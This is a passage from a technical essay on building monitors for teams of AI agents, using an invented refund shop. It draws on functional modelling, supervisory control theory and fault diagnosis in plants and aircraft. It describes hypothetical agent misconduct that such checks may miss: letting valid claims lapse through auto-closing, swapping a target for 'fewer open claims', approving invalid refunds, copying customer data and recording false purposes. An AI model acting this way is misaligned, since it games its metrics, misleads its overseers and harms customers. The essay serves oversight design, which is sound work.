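Lind classifies kinds of control using the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's theory of action. Von Wright describes an action with three states, written pTqIr and read as "p, then q, instead of r". Here p is the state before the action, q is the state after it, and r is the state that would have held if nobody had acted. The description includes r because the change from p to q might have happened anyway. For a single condition that is either true or false, this gives four kinds of intervention, and Lind matches each to a type of control that engineers already recognise.

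| Type of control | p before | p after | p without the action | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering (produce p) | False | True | False | Paying an approved claim |
| Regulation (maintain p) | True | True | False | Keeping spending within the budget |
| Tripping (destroy p) | True | False | True | Withdrawing a key that an agent has misused |
| Interlocking (suppress p) | False | False | True | Blocking a duplicate payment |

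Successful regulation and interlocking leave p unchanged, so a log that records only changes looks the same whether an agent blocked forty duplicate payments or had none to block. The log also has to include attempts.

The log also doesn't record intentions. Destroying p and producing its opposite are physically the same action, but Lind keeps both descriptions because they express different intentions. A designer adds a safety system to prevent a bad state and an ordinary controller to bring about a good one. In the shop, an entry that closes a claim looks the same whether the agent has settled the case or just wants it out of the queue.

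In Lind's method, the modeller supplies the intention from knowledge of the design, because the method can't discover it from the outside. This is safe for a thermostat, which has no purposes beyond those its designer gave it, but less safe for an AI agent, which may be working towards something other than what the modeller wrote down. Even for ordinary machinery, Lind found control functions harder to model than flows of mass and energy (*Modeling goals and functions of control and safety systems*, 2005). The 2011 paper concludes that a means-end analysis of an automated plant can't sensibly treat process and control separately.

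### An autopilot that didn't fit in one hierarchy

In a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, Amelink tried to put a real controller, the Total Energy Control System (TECS), into a means-ends hierarchy. TECS is an automatic flight control system that the engineer Lambregts developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

Conventional systems of that time had two separate loops. One controlled the aircraft's vertical path with the elevator, a movable surface on the tail, and the other controlled its speed with the throttle. The two loops interfered with each other. When the aircraft began a steeper climb, the speed loop opened the throttle only after the speed had dropped.

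Lambregts started from the aircraft's energy instead. An aircraft of mass m at height h and speed V has a total energy of E = mgh + ½mV², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing the rate of change of E by the aircraft's weight and speed gives γ + V̇/g, where γ is the angle of climb and V̇ is the rate of change of speed. The throttle mainly controls this sum, because the engines add energy. The elevator mainly controls the difference, V̇/g − γ, because tilting the aircraft exchanges speed for height. TECS therefore calculates both commands together. NASA tested it on a modified Boeing 737 in the mid-1980s, and the pilots liked how predictably it behaved.

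A controller with such a clear principle should be easy to place in a means-ends hierarchy. Amelink put safety, production and efficiency at the top, the energy principle at the level of abstract function, and the control diagrams at generalized function. He left out the two lowest levels because he lacked details of the hardware and could have filled them only with generic terms.

In Amelink's earlier analysis of a pilot flying by hand, energy had dominated the abstract function level, but for TECS it was only one of many principles there. Others concerned keeping the control loops stable, limiting sudden movements for the passengers' comfort, and deciding whether speed or path should take priority when the engines were already at full power. Some came from rules rather than physics. For example, air traffic control limits aircraft to 250 knots below 10,000 feet, so during a descent TECS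 gives full priority to slowing down. With all of these principles on one diagram, the energy principle was hard to find. Grouping the parts differently made it visible again but hid other principles.

Amelink's solution was to stack five small means-ends hierarchies, one for each layer of the system. From bottom to top, the layers are the aircraft, the control of its engines and elevator, the energy calculation, the modes that a pilot can select, and the logic that coordinates everything else. Each complete layer serves as a function for the layer above it. For example, the engineer who designs the energy calculation treats it as an entire control problem, but the pilot's modes simply use it.

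The stack made the diagram readable, but the layers still depended on each other, because the energy principle would stop working if their settings didn't match. The hierarchy also couldn't show whether a given control diagram achieved the principle, so a person had to read the diagram and judge, and would have to do so again if it changed. Published descriptions of TECS left out how the coordinating logic worked internally, so Amelink assumed that this logic followed the same principles as the rest.

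Amelink analysed a finished system with a consistent design and a good deal of documentation. An agent team will usually have a less consistent design and less documentation. The good flight tests are evidence for Lambregts's design, not for analysing controllers with a means-ends hierarchy, because Lambregts built TECS long before Amelink analysed it.

In Amelink's study of sailboat racing, people take the place of the automation. A crew can't plan its tactics without knowing how fast it can turn the boat, which depends on the crew's own skill. Amelink concluded that the crew's performance was part of the work domain and gave it a separate layer. An orchestrator depends on its worker agents in much the same way.

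### When a rule at one level binds the next

Even with the agents in the right place, a rule about the upper levels may have no effect on what happens below. *Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2018) gives conditions under which such a rule does have an effect. In the paper, a supervisor is a program that enforces a requirement by blocking some of an agent's actions, while leaving the agent as free as possible. Some actions are uncontrollable, meaning the supervisor can't prevent them.

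Their example is a shipment going from a warehouse to a café. A high-level model contains actions such as taking a route or delivering the goods. A low-level model contains the individual roads, the unloading and the customer's signature. A priority shipment must never be delayed, but route C passes through a place where bad weather or roadworks may hold it up, and the supervisor can't prevent either. Using only the high-level model, the supervisor can rule out route C and approve route A followed by route B. Route B can use either of two roads, and the supervisor leaves that choice to the agent.

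For this to work, the two models must agree on the facts and on what the agent can do next. A high-level action must be possible exactly when there is some low-level way to carry it out. The agent must also be monitorable, meaning every complete run at the low level amounts to a series of high-level actions. Each finished piece of low-level behaviour must match exactly one high-level action, or the supervisor couldn't tell what the agent had done.

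The remaining condition, local controllability, is the hardest to meet. If the supervisor can restrict the agent to certain high-level actions, it must also be able to restrict the agent to low-level ways of doing exactly those actions, and vice versa. Banihashemi and colleagues give an example where this fails. Action α consists of step a followed by u₁, action β consists of step a followed by u₂, and the supervisor can prevent neither u₁ nor u₂. In the high-level model, the supervisor appears able to allow α and forbid β. But once the agent has taken step a, either u₁ or u₂ may follow, so the supervisor has to allow both actions or forbid both.

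The trick with the refund queue fits this pattern closely. After an agent asks a customer a question, either the customer replies or the software closes the case. The owner can make a rule that agents may ask questions but may not let valid claims lapse. But both outcomes start with the same message, and a supervisor that controls only the agents can't make a customer reply, so it can enforce the rule only by banning questions. If the supervisor could also switch off automatic closing, it could enforce the rule and still allow questions.

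Banihashemi and colleagues prove that, when all the conditions hold, a supervisor can plan with the high-level model and then work out the details one action at a time. This supervisor allows exactly the same behaviour as one that searches every low-level possibility from the start, and it generally needs much less computation.

This is a mathematical result with one small worked example. Banihashemi and colleagues leave methods for checking local controllability in a given system to later work. Their levels also differ from Rasmussen's, because moving down a level only adds detail, as when a route is broken into roads. The theory does allow a high-level fact to stand for a combination of low-level ones. For instance, "delivered" means that someone has unloaded the goods and the customer has signed. "The customer's data is safe" would need a similar translation, but probably no one could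 write a complete one.

### Three ways to model an agent team

The owner of the refund shop could list the agents as equipment in the work domain, treat them as controllers outside it, or draw a second hierarchy for them and link it to the first. The queue trick shows what a monitor could see under each option.

| Modelling choice | Where the agents appear | What a monitor can see | What stays hidden |
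|---|---|---|---|
| Agents as equipment | Beside the payment service, with their abilities and limits | An agent that can ask customers questions can also cause cases to close | The target each agent is working towards |
| Agents as controllers outside the domain | Nowhere; the model covers claims, money, data and permissions | Several hundred claims left without a decision | Which agent caused this, and on whose instruction |
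| Two linked hierarchies | In a control hierarchy, with links to the functions they act on | One agent's target is the number of open requests, although the function it acts on is deciding claims | Any change to the team since the last update |

Listing the agents as equipment works well for questions about access, such as which agents share a key. It works less well for questions about behaviour because, while a pump's limits come from its construction, an agent's actions depend heavily on its instructions, which can change with each task.

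Leaving the agents out of the hierarchy gives the most durable model, because the money and the claims have to add up whoever handles them. Hollnagel and Lind defined the control problem so that the decision-maker could be a person, a machine or a combination of the two. On that view, the owner could replace the agents with clerks without redrawing the work domain. This model also takes the least work to maintain. Its weakness is that, after an alarm, the owner knows that claims are disappearing but not which agent to stop.

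Two linked hierarchies help with that. The owner can follow a link from the missing decisions to the agent that acts on them, and from there to the orchestrator's instruction. The fault here lies in the instruction, which the orchestrator could give to another agent, so stopping this one would achieve little. But TECS shows how much work it takes to model a control system properly, even one that doesn't change.

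In principle, the three choices are compatible. If control is a relation, as Lind argues, the checking agent can be a controller relative to the claims and equipment relative to the orchestrator. A shop with limited time should probably start by leaving the agents outside the hierarchy, which is enough to reveal the trick, and then add links for the agents that can move money or read customer data. This advice is based on an invented shop, and the work on aircraft and process plants supports it only indirectly.

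### Agents that change the team during a run

So far we have assumed that the team stays the same throughout a task. Real agents may rewrite their own subgoals or create new agents partway through, and some of these changes matter much more than others.

In Lind's heat loop, the temperature controller changes the flow controller's target whenever conditions require it, and the model stays correct because the target always refers to the flow of water. Similarly, an orchestrator can tell the checking agent to handle 500 claims a day instead of 300, and the control hierarchy stays correct. But if the agent replaces "decide each claim" with "reduce the number of open claims", the target refers to a different quantity, and its link to the function of deciding claims no longer holds. A monitor could detect this change if it recorded which quantity each target refers to as well as the target's value.

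A new agent adds an entry to the control hierarchy but doesn't change the process hierarchy, as long as it uses tools and permissions that the model already lists. Someone still has to decide what the new agent is for, just as a person has to reinterpret the control diagram of TECS after every change. Engineers revise an autopilot occasionally, but an orchestrator might create a dozen agents in a minute. No person could keep up, so the owner would have to let a language model decide what each agent is for, and would then have to worry about the language model's mistakes as well.

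Adding agents or tools can also undermine the guarantees of formal supervision. A new agent may do something that matches no high-level action, which makes the team no longer monitorable. A new tool may start a process that the supervisor can't stop, which can break local controllability. Banihashemi and colleagues leave to future work even the milder case in which an agent only acquires new information while it runs.

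The shop could respond by requiring agents to be monitorable before they get access. Its software would issue a key to a new agent only after the orchestrator had recorded the agent's function and target, and would pause any agent whose actions matched nothing in the model. The software would also have to tie each key to one agent so that an existing agent couldn't pass its key to a new one. These rules would slow the team down and would sometimes stop an agent that had found a better way to do its job. The orchestrator could also record a false purpose, but the new agent could still use only the tools that its key opened, and its payments would still have to match approved claims.

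## Turning the hierarchy into checks

A finished hierarchy shows the owner of the refund shop what every tool and function is for. But it can't alert the owner to a problem until someone turns its entries into pass-or-fail tests that run while the agents are working.

### From a working system to a list of tests

The case for deriving tests this way starts from the Risø group's point that a fault breaks at least one of the constraints that hold in a working plant, so detecting a fault means detecting a broken constraint. Vicente and Rasmussen trace these constraints to the laws of nature, company policy and the law, the plant's purpose, and what the equipment can do and how it fits together.

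Each constraint relates several variables, and a monitor that lacks one of them can't check whether the constraint holds. If 10 litres a second flow into a tank, the level may be rising or falling, depending on how much flows out. Nobody knows in advance which constraint the next fault will break. In *Self-Reference as a Problem in the Control of Complex Systems*, Hollnagel and Lind (1982) consider it impossible to predict every way a large industrial process can malfunction. The monitor therefore needs every constraint that matters to the system's goals, and every variable in each one.

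That list is long, but much shorter than a list of faults. A cracked pipe and a drain left open by a worker, for example, will upset the same mass balance. *Coping with complexity* (Rasmussen and Lind, 1981) makes a similar comparison for alarm systems. Designers of a conventional system have to specify patterns of alarms, and the number of possible patterns is practically infinite, whereas a model of the plant's functions is a closed set with clear limits.

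Other engineers arrived at the idea independently. Vicente and Rasmussen describe a program by Davis that troubleshoots digital circuits without a list of known faults. It works out the values a healthy circuit would produce and compares them with the measured values, so it can diagnose a fault that nobody has seen before. Control engineers similarly compare a plant's measurements with the predictions of a mathematical model, and call the difference a residual. The control engineers' systems detect and diagnose faults automatically, while Vicente and Rasmussen leave both jobs to the operator. A team of agents may take thousands of actions in an hour, so its monitor would have to do at least the detection automatically.

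The argument is weakest where it claims to cover every fault, because a monitor can test only the constraints that somebody wrote down. If a system works properly only when all its constraints hold, a fault must break one of them, almost by definition, but that constraint may not be on the list. A boiler's water and energy balances can be perfect while it fills the house with carbon monoxide, and the monitor won't detect this unless the analyst also listed clean air as a constraint.

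Some faults also break no constraint at first. A seized standby pump doesn't upset any balance until someone needs it. The analyst can add the constraint that the pump must be able to start, but checking this constraint means starting the pump occasionally. Faults can cancel each other out, too. If a tank leaks 1 litre a second and its inflow meter reads 1 litre a second too low, the readings still agree.

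Constraints that come from physics also need care, because faults never break the laws of nature. When a tank leaks, the total mass of water stays the same, but the leak violates the designers' assumption that water can leave only through the outlet. Lind and Zhang (2014), in *Functional Modelling for Fault Diagnosis and its application for NPP*, argue that departure from a physical model is a poor definition of a fault, because a fault also depends on what people require of the plant. A pump that runs slower than the model predicts may still do all that anyone needs, and a plant can follow its model exactly while failing to deliver what is required. They instead define faults as departures from goals and purposes. This definition is also more useful for a refund department, which has no physical model to compare against.

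### A tank that fills too slowly

Suppose water flows into a tank at 10 litres a second and out at 8. In 60 seconds the tank should gain (10 − 8) × 60 = 120 litres, but the level gauge shows a gain of only 60. The residual is 60 litres, or 1 litre a second.

A hole that loses 1 litre a second would explain this. So would an inflow meter that reads 10 when the true flow is 9, an outflow meter that reads 8 when the true flow is 9, or a level gauge that shows half the real change. The balance shows that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is a real loss or a false reading. Another constraint may narrow the possibilities. If the pump's speed and the valve's setting also imply an inflow of 10 litres a second, the inflow meter is probably right, which leaves the outlet, the gauge and the tank itself to check.

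Real meters never agree exactly, so the designer has to decide how large a residual should trigger an alarm. If each flow meter can be wrong by 2%, the two together could produce a residual of about 22 litres in a minute with no leak. An alarm set at 25 litres would catch the leak in this example, but would usually miss one of 0.3 litres a second, which loses only 18 litres in a minute. Waiting longer doesn't help if the meters are always wrong by the same amount, because their error adds up as steadily as the loss.

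### A thousand refund claims

The shop can do the same arithmetic with claims and money. Of the first 1,000 claims, the agents have paid 620, refused 300 and left 80 pending. These add up to 1,000, so no claim has left the queue without a decision.

The agents approved €31,000 for the 620 paid claims, but the payment service sent €33,400, leaving a residual of €2,400. Counting claims couldn't have revealed this, because each claim counts once whatever the customer receives. The average approved claim is €50, so 48 duplicate payments of that size would account for the difference. A single misplaced decimal point would not, because the payment service accepts at most €500 per payment, so at least five payments must be wrong. Comparing each payment with its own approval would find them, and would also catch errors that cancel out in the total, such as one customer receiving €40 too much and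 another €40 too little.

Now suppose the agents pay the approved amounts correctly, but approve 100 of the claims they should have refused. The figures become 720 paid, 200 refused and 80 pending, which still add up to 1,000, and the money sent still equals the money approved. Every balance holds, even though about one payment in seven goes to someone the shop owes nothing.

The argument from constraints barely holds in this case. The agents broke the constraint that the shop pays only valid claims. The monitor missed this because it had no variable for a claim's actual validity and used the agents' verdict instead. It's as if the person draining the tank had also recorded the outflow. The shop needs a source that the agents didn't write, so someone has to re-check claims against the purchase records.

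Nobody has to re-check all 720 payments. About 86% of them (620 of 720) are valid, so the chance that 20 random payments are all valid is roughly 0.861²⁰, or 5%. A sample of 20 therefore includes at least one invalid payment about 95% of the time. Rarer errors need a much larger sample. If the agents had paid only 10 invalid claims, making 630 payments in all, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them only a little over a quarter of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 160 checks.

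The sample also has to be random, and the agents shouldn't be able to predict it. Sampling payments can't find valid claims that an agent refused, so refusals need their own sample. Purchase records won't settle every case, because they show that a customer bought a lamp but not whether it arrived broken.

### Following the links up and down

Balances use the relations within a level. The links between levels provide two other kinds of check.

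An upward check tests whether an action serves a stated purpose, while a downward check goes through the stated purposes to see whether the system is still serving each one. Operators in Rasmussen and Lind's 1981 report also look in both directions, up a level to judge how much a disturbance matters and down a level to find its cause or something else that could do the job.

The report also distinguishes several ways one process can support another, which makes the downward check more specific. A process may perform part of the function above it, as flowing water does when it carries heat. It may supply energy or material, or keep some condition within limits, such as the state of a pump's bearings. If the purpose is to pay valid claims, a downward check could test whether the payment service is sending money, whether approved claims are reaching it, and whether its access key still works.

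The refund shop shows what each kind of check would miss.

| What happens | Balances | Upward check | Downward check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent pays 48 customers twice | Alarm: the shop sent more than it approved | No alarm: each payment goes to a customer with a valid claim | No alarm until the budget runs short |
| No agent works on the 80 pending claims | No alarm: the count includes pending claims | No alarm: there is no action to check | Alarm: customers with valid claims are still waiting |
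| An agent runs an unrelated program on the shop's servers | No alarm | Alarm: no purpose calls for it | No alarm while refunds continue as usual |
| The checking agent copies a customer's whole order history into its notes | No alarm: the original record is still there | No alarm: the history helps to judge the claim | Alarm only if someone tracks where customer data goes |
| Agents pay 100 invalid claims | No alarm | No alarm: each one looks like paying a valid claim | Alarm only if someone re-checks the claims |

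Copying the order history serves one purpose but harms another, customer privacy. A simple upward check misses the harm because it stops as soon as it finds a purpose for the action. Rasmussen and Lind point out that designers face the same problem. After choosing a means of carrying out a function, they have to go back up a level and evaluate its side effects there. A more careful upward check would do this for every action, looking for purposes the action might damage as well as those it serves. This takes extra work because the links in a means-ends hierarchy show what things are for, but not what harm they could do.

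Lind and Zhang give a mechanical example of the same conflict. In a ship's cooling system, the heat exchanger passes heat from the engine's fresh water to seawater and keeps the seawater out of the engine. A hole in the exchanger would hardly affect the heat transfer at first, but the exchanger would no longer keep the seawater out. Lind's multilevel flow modelling has a separate function, called a barrier, for preventing a transfer. The checking agent needs a barrier too, since it should pass on its verdict but hold back the rest of the customer's record. The monitor has to test this barrier directly, for example by searching the agent's notes for details that the claim doesn't require.

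Detecting a conflict doesn't resolve it. An agent may have a good reason to open an old order, and only the owner can decide how much privacy to give up to catch one more false claim. The upward check also can't rely on agents' own stated purposes, which may be false.

### Tracing an alarm to its cause

A failed check starts a search for the cause. Rasmussen and Lind wanted a computer to do the preliminary work for this search. It would combine the plant's measurements into a description of the actual state at each level, and compare each description with a target state supplied mostly by the plant's designers. No meter measures an energy flow directly, for instance, so the computer would have to calculate it from other readings.

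Warnings tend to appear first at the bottom, where the fault is, but Rasmussen and Lind recommend starting the search at the top. The operator first judges whether the disturbance threatens production or safety, in case the plant needs to shut down. The operator then checks whether other equipment can take over, and looks for the broken part only after that. Rasmussen and Lind present this as a design and report no experiment showing that operators would do better with it.

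With multilevel flow modelling, a program could do the search alone. *An introduction to multilevel flow modeling* (Lind, 2011) explains the method with a water mill. Water from a channel turns a wheel, the wheel drives a millstone, and the stone grinds grain into flour. The model has separate networks for water, energy and grain, joined by means-ends links. The water network is a means of supplying energy, and the energy network is a means of moving grain through the stones. Each network consists of a few standard functions. A source provides material or energy, a transport moves it, a storage holds it, a sink receives it, and a balance keeps inflow equal to outflow.

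A diagnosis program works with rough states such as "low flow" or "high volume" instead of litres. Standard rules connect the states of neighbouring functions. If too little water flows into a storage, its volume falls, and that may reduce the flow out of it. The program can apply these rules forwards to predict consequences or backwards to find possible causes. If the mill produces too little flour, the program can trace one path back through the stone's energy supply to the water in the wheel's buckets and then to the channel. The same rules apply to a mill and a nuclear reactor, so an engineer who has modelled either doesn't need to write new ones. Because the states are rough, the program could establish that a tank is filling too slowly, but not that it is losing 1 litre a second.

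Larsson developed three methods for using such models on industrial processes in *Diagnosis based on explicit means-end models* (1996). Measurement validation looks for readings that contradict each other. Alarm analysis separates the alarms that a fault causes directly from those that may only be consequences. The third method diagnoses the fault itself. Larsson's later overview, *Diagnostic reasoning based on means-end models*, describes the algorithms as fast enough to work very well in real time, which matters in a control room and would matter even more with agents.

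Lind and Zhang trace a single alarm all the way down through the ship's cooling system. One pump circulates fresh water around the engine, and another moves the seawater that takes away the heat. A standby pump can replace the seawater pump. If the standby also fails, water from a tank can flow through the heat exchanger by gravity.

The alarm is that too little heat is leaving the engine. From this, the program finds three possible areas for the fault: the fresh-water loop, the heat exchanger and the seawater loop. Lind and Zhang follow the third, where too little heat is passing from the exchanger to the sea. This can happen because too little seawater is flowing, which can happen because the main seawater pump isn't moving it. The pump may have stopped because too little energy is reaching it.

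Each level on this path gives a different description of the same fault, and suggests a different remedy.

| Level of description | What is wrong | What the crew can do |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | The engine is not losing enough heat | Restore the energy balance by any available means |
| Coolant | Seawater is not flowing | Let water from the tank run through the heat exchanger |
| Pressure | The main pump is not pushing the water | Start the standby pump |
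| Motor | The pump's motor has stopped | Restart or repair the motor |

A crew that sees only the bottom row may spend its time repairing a motor while the engine overheats. Lind and Zhang note that repair makes sense only if the crew has spare parts and enough time. Otherwise it needs a substitute, and in a dangerous situation it should protect the plant before it knows the cause. In the refund shop, the owner could pause all payments as soon as the €2,400 residual appears and investigate afterwards.

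The program's path matches a fault analysis that Lind and Zhang had already done by hand, so the example shows that the method works as intended, but not that it can find anything unexpected. The path also ends with a set of possible causes, and the crew would need other readings to choose between them. Lind and Zhang say that the reasoning is complete "within the scope of the model", so the program will find a blocked seawater inlet only if the model includes a function that the blockage disturbs.

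### Ranking the suspects

A serious fault in a nuclear plant can set off hundreds of alarms at once. Song, Reinartz and colleagues (2023), in *MFM-based alarm root-cause analysis and ranking for nuclear power plants*, explain that Larsson's alarm analysis isn't enough in that situation because it assumes the root cause is one of the alarms. It therefore can't identify a broken part that has no alarm. The method in Dahlstrand's *Consequence analysis theory for alarm analysis* (2002) includes the older algorithms as a special case and gives the operator several explanations that fit the observed state of the plant.

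Song and colleagues rank the possible causes of a plant's alarms. Their program traces each alarm back to candidate causes, then works forwards from each candidate to the symptoms it should produce. A good candidate explains most of the observed symptoms and predicts few others. In their worked example, one candidate predicts eleven symptoms, including five of the six observed, so its score is 5/6 × 5/11, or about 0.38.

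They tested the program on a full-scale pressurized water reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. Their model covered the reactor's cooling system and included 25 possible root causes. In one test they opened a relief valve on the pressurizer and left it open, which is how coolant escaped at Three Mile Island. The program ranked the valve first and a leak elsewhere in the pressurizer second. Both would lower the pressure, but only an open relief valve would raise the level in the tank that collects its steam. In the other two tests, a pump failure and an injection of boric acid, which slows the nuclear reaction, the program also ranked the true cause first.

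This is a better result than the ship example, because the program had to choose between plausible causes. But there were only three tests, and in each the true cause was one of the 25 in the model. Song and colleagues also counted every visible rise or fall in a reading as an alarm, even if it hadn't reached the plant's alarm threshold, so the program may have had more alarms to use than a control room would.

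In the pump test, a missing constraint left one of the six symptoms unexplained. Water entering the reactor's cooling system normally cools the water leaving it. When the pump failed, that cooling stopped and the outgoing flow changed. The model didn't include this effect, so the program couldn't trace the symptom to the pump. It still identified the pump from the other five symptoms, but it couldn't have done so if the unexplained symptom had been the only one.

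Song and colleagues assume a single root cause in their tests, and their program can't distinguish one fault from several simultaneous faults. That assumption may be acceptable in a plant where serious faults are rare and mostly independent, but it is worse for AI agents because several copies of the same model may make the same mistake at once, or one agent may copy another's error.

### Diagnosis with language models

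Building these models takes expert time, and recent work uses language models to reduce it. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (Marandi, Hu and Modarres, 2025) uses Dynamic Master Logic, a related functional model in which the links between levels also represent "why" and "how". The model is stored as a knowledge graph, a network of facts that a program can search, and combined with a language model. The case study is an auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies a nuclear plant's steam generators when the main supply fails.

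*Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (2026) focuses on how to build the hierarchy. A language model retrieves information about a system and helps turn it into a functional model. Faults then appear as departures from what the system should be doing, such as a loss of flow or of information. Loss of information is also relevant to agent teams, where an instruction or a fact can go missing between two agents. Having a language model rebuild the hierarchy whenever a tool changed might also keep it up to date. But if the rebuilt hierarchy left out the two-day closing rule, the shop would lose the check that depends on it without being alerted.

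Other projects use a different method to find the fault and a language model or a functional model to explain it. *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses multilevel flow modelling to make a machine-learning system's diagnoses easier for nuclear operators to understand. PRO-AID, a program from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, detects faults from the physics of a plant and ranks the likely causes by probability. A language model then puts the result into plain words. Argonne has used the program in simulator studies with plant operators and on equipment data from two American utilities. A fluent explanation can make a wrong diagnosis sound right, so it is useful for operators to check whether the diagnosed fault would produce the observed symptoms. Nuclear Engineering International's *LLMs and fault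 diagnosis* describes how they can do this by reasoning forwards from PRO-AID's diagnosis.

All of these projects diagnose physical plants. The refund shop's €2,400 residual suggests how the same tracing might work for agents. The alarm is at the level of abstract function, where more money leaves than the agents approved. One level down, suppose the log shows 668 payments for 620 approvals. The fault then lies in how the agents match or send payments, and the sums they approve can be ruled out for now. Below that is a payment service that doesn't reject duplicates. An agent that resends a payment whenever the confirmation arrives late would explain the 48 extra payments, and the log would show whether this happened.

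This works because money, much like water, leaves its source when it moves. Customer data can be copied while the original stays in place, so a rule that checks for a drop at the source will never detect the copying. Agents can also work around faults. A pump that loses power stops, but an agent that can't reach the payment service may try to settle the claim by email, and the fault will then spread along a route that isn't in the model. The 100 invalid claims trigger no alarm to trace until a random check finds one.

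## Choosing measurements the checks can trust

The monitor missed the 100 invalid claims because it relied on the agents' own verdicts. Even a correct constraint can miss a fault or raise a false alarm because of the readings it receives.

### One bad gauge, several wrong levels

Most sensors measure quantities near the bottom of the hierarchy, so the display has to calculate most higher-level ones from their readings. In DURESS, for example, it calculates the energy stored in a reservoir as E = ρcVT, taking the temperature T from a thermometer and the volume V from a level gauge.

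Suppose a reservoir holds 100 litres of water at 40 °C and a faulty gauge suddenly jumps to 110 litres. The water holds about 16.7 megajoules of heat relative to 0 °C, but the display now calculates 18.4, so 10 litres of water and 1.7 megajoules seem to have come from nowhere. One of the plant's purposes is to meet demand, and the reservoir now seems better able to do that than it is. The faulty gauge has put false information on several levels, and the operator may think several things have gone wrong.

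A careful operator can still identify the faulty instrument. Ten litres of real water at 10 °C would have cooled the reservoir to about 37 °C, but the thermometer still reads 40 °C, so the gauge is probably wrong. But suppose the reservoir has no thermometer, and the display calculates the temperature by dividing the energy that has gone in by the volume. With the false volume, it shows about 36 °C, which is close to the temperature that real cold water would have produced, so the calculated temperature seems to confirm the bad reading.

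Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged such problems in 1992. Sensor readings are always noisy and nobody has an exact model of a plant, so the readings will differ a little from what the constraints predict even when nothing is wrong. They wanted experiments on how well operators would cope with these differences. Some variables, particularly the higher-level ones, also have no sensor. Engineers can sometimes calculate the missing value, and Vicente and Rasmussen cite a method for deriving a corrected water level in a plant where the raw level is misleading. But errors in the model or the other sensors can make a calculated value wrong, as the false 36 °C shows.

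An ecological interface might make bad data more dangerous, because people tend to believe what a display shows them. Vicente and Rasmussen describe an experiment by Hollnagel in which control engineers often treated a process as if its physical structure matched the picture on the screen. In Smith's study of management decisions, people given a deliberately incomplete decision tree did worse than people given none. But an ecological interface also shows how readings relate to each other, so a false reading has more chances to contradict another one.

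### Noisy sensors and missing sensors

An ecological interface can still help people control a plant when some of the plant's sensors are noisy. In *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) gradually increased the noise in some of the low-level sensors of DURESS III, a later version of the two-reservoir plant. At every level of noise, people with the ecological interface reached their targets faster than people with a different display, with fewer and shorter swings around the target.

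That is encouraging, but the measure was how well people controlled the plant, not whether they could tell which sensor was at fault. A monitor for agents has to find the fault. An operator can often hold a temperature steady by reacting to a jittery reading without knowing why it jitters.

Missing sensors are a more serious problem. *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (Reising, 1999) compared an ecological interface with a mimic display on a simulated pasteurization plant. In some conditions, dedicated sensors supplied the readings for the higher-level values, while in others the interface had to derive those values from measurements taken further away in the plant.

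The higher-level information seemed to help diagnosis when it came from dedicated sensors. When it came from distant ones, the ecological interface still helped people detect faults and reason about them in general terms, but their diagnoses were less accurate. In results Reising later published in a journal, the ecological interface with full instrumentation gave the best diagnosis. Reducing the instrumentation hurt performance much more with the ecological interface than with the mimic display. With the minimum set of sensors, the ecological interface did slightly worse than the mimic display, but the difference was not statistically significant.

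Distance matters because something can go wrong between the sensor and the place the display describes. If the only flow meter is at the pump, the display may use the pump reading as the flow into the heater. If the pipe between them leaks, that flow is wrong, and so is the heater's energy balance. A mimic display would show one reading at the pump and leave the heater blank, which is less informative but lets the operator see that the flow there isn't being measured.

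This result should worry anyone who wants to build a monitor for agents from whatever data is available. If every level of the refund shop's hierarchy were filled, many of the entries would come from what the agents wrote about their own work, even though the hierarchy would look thorough. It may be better to mark such entries as unmeasured. In Reising's experiment, too, control was affected less than diagnosis. Sensor failures didn't appear to harm steady control with either display.

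### Wrong advice about an aircraft

Supervising an agent team is more like deciding whether to let a program carry out its plan than like holding a temperature steady. *Ecological Interface Design: Sensor Failures in Air Traffic Control Decision-Making* (Bijsterbosch, 2015) describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology on the first kind of task. Sixteen students and researchers supervised a simulated air traffic system that advised where aircraft should go. None was a professional controller, but all already knew the display.

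The controller's main job was to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart. When the controller selected an aircraft, the display drew a ring of every speed and heading it could take. Each nearby aircraft blocked part of the ring with a triangle. Any speed and heading inside a triangle would eventually bring the two aircraft too close, while those in the clear parts of the ring were safe. Each triangle pointed roughly towards the other aircraft and had an angle of 2 sin⁻¹(5/d), where d is the distance between the two in nautical miles. The angle is 60° for an aircraft 10 miles away and 29° for one 20 miles away.

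Ground radar supplied the positions on the display's map, while the triangles came from positions that the aircraft broadcast, which depend on each aircraft's own navigation equipment. In the runs with a fault, one aircraft reported itself 7.5 nautical miles behind its true position. An error of that size had occurred in real traffic.

Suppose that aircraft is flying straight at the selected one from 12.5 miles away but reports 20 miles. Its triangle shrinks from 47° to 29°, and some dangerous courses look safe. If it is crossing from the side, the triangle also points in the wrong direction. In the experiment, the error created a false gap between two triangles, and the automation advised flying through it. The advice looked right on the ring because the ring and the automation used the same false report. Only a comparison with the radar map could expose the error.

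Eight participants had an extra tool that showed the means-ends links. When they pointed at an aircraft on the map, its triangle lit up, and when they clicked on a triangle, its aircraft lit up. The other eight had to use each triangle's direction and width to work out which aircraft it belonged to.

Each run lasted just over three minutes, with traffic moving at three times its real speed, and gave the participant four pieces of advice. Participants rated each piece and accepted or rejected it. If they didn't answer within 30 seconds, the automation would go ahead anyway. In a run with a fault, three of the four pieces were wrong. Bijsterbosch had scripted all the advice, although the participants believed a computer was generating it. Some runs had orderly streams of traffic, and others had about as many aircraft crossing from scattered directions, which left less clear space in the ring.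 Participants thought aloud so that the experimenter could record whether they had identified the faulty aircraft.

| Wrong advice accepted, out of 24 | Orderly traffic | Scattered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Without visible links | 17 | 21 |
| With visible links | 13 | 16 |

People with the links accepted less of the wrong advice than the other group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they still accepted more than half of it. In the runs without a fault, they rejected 9 of 64 correct pieces of advice, compared with 8 of 64 in the other group, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious of all advice.

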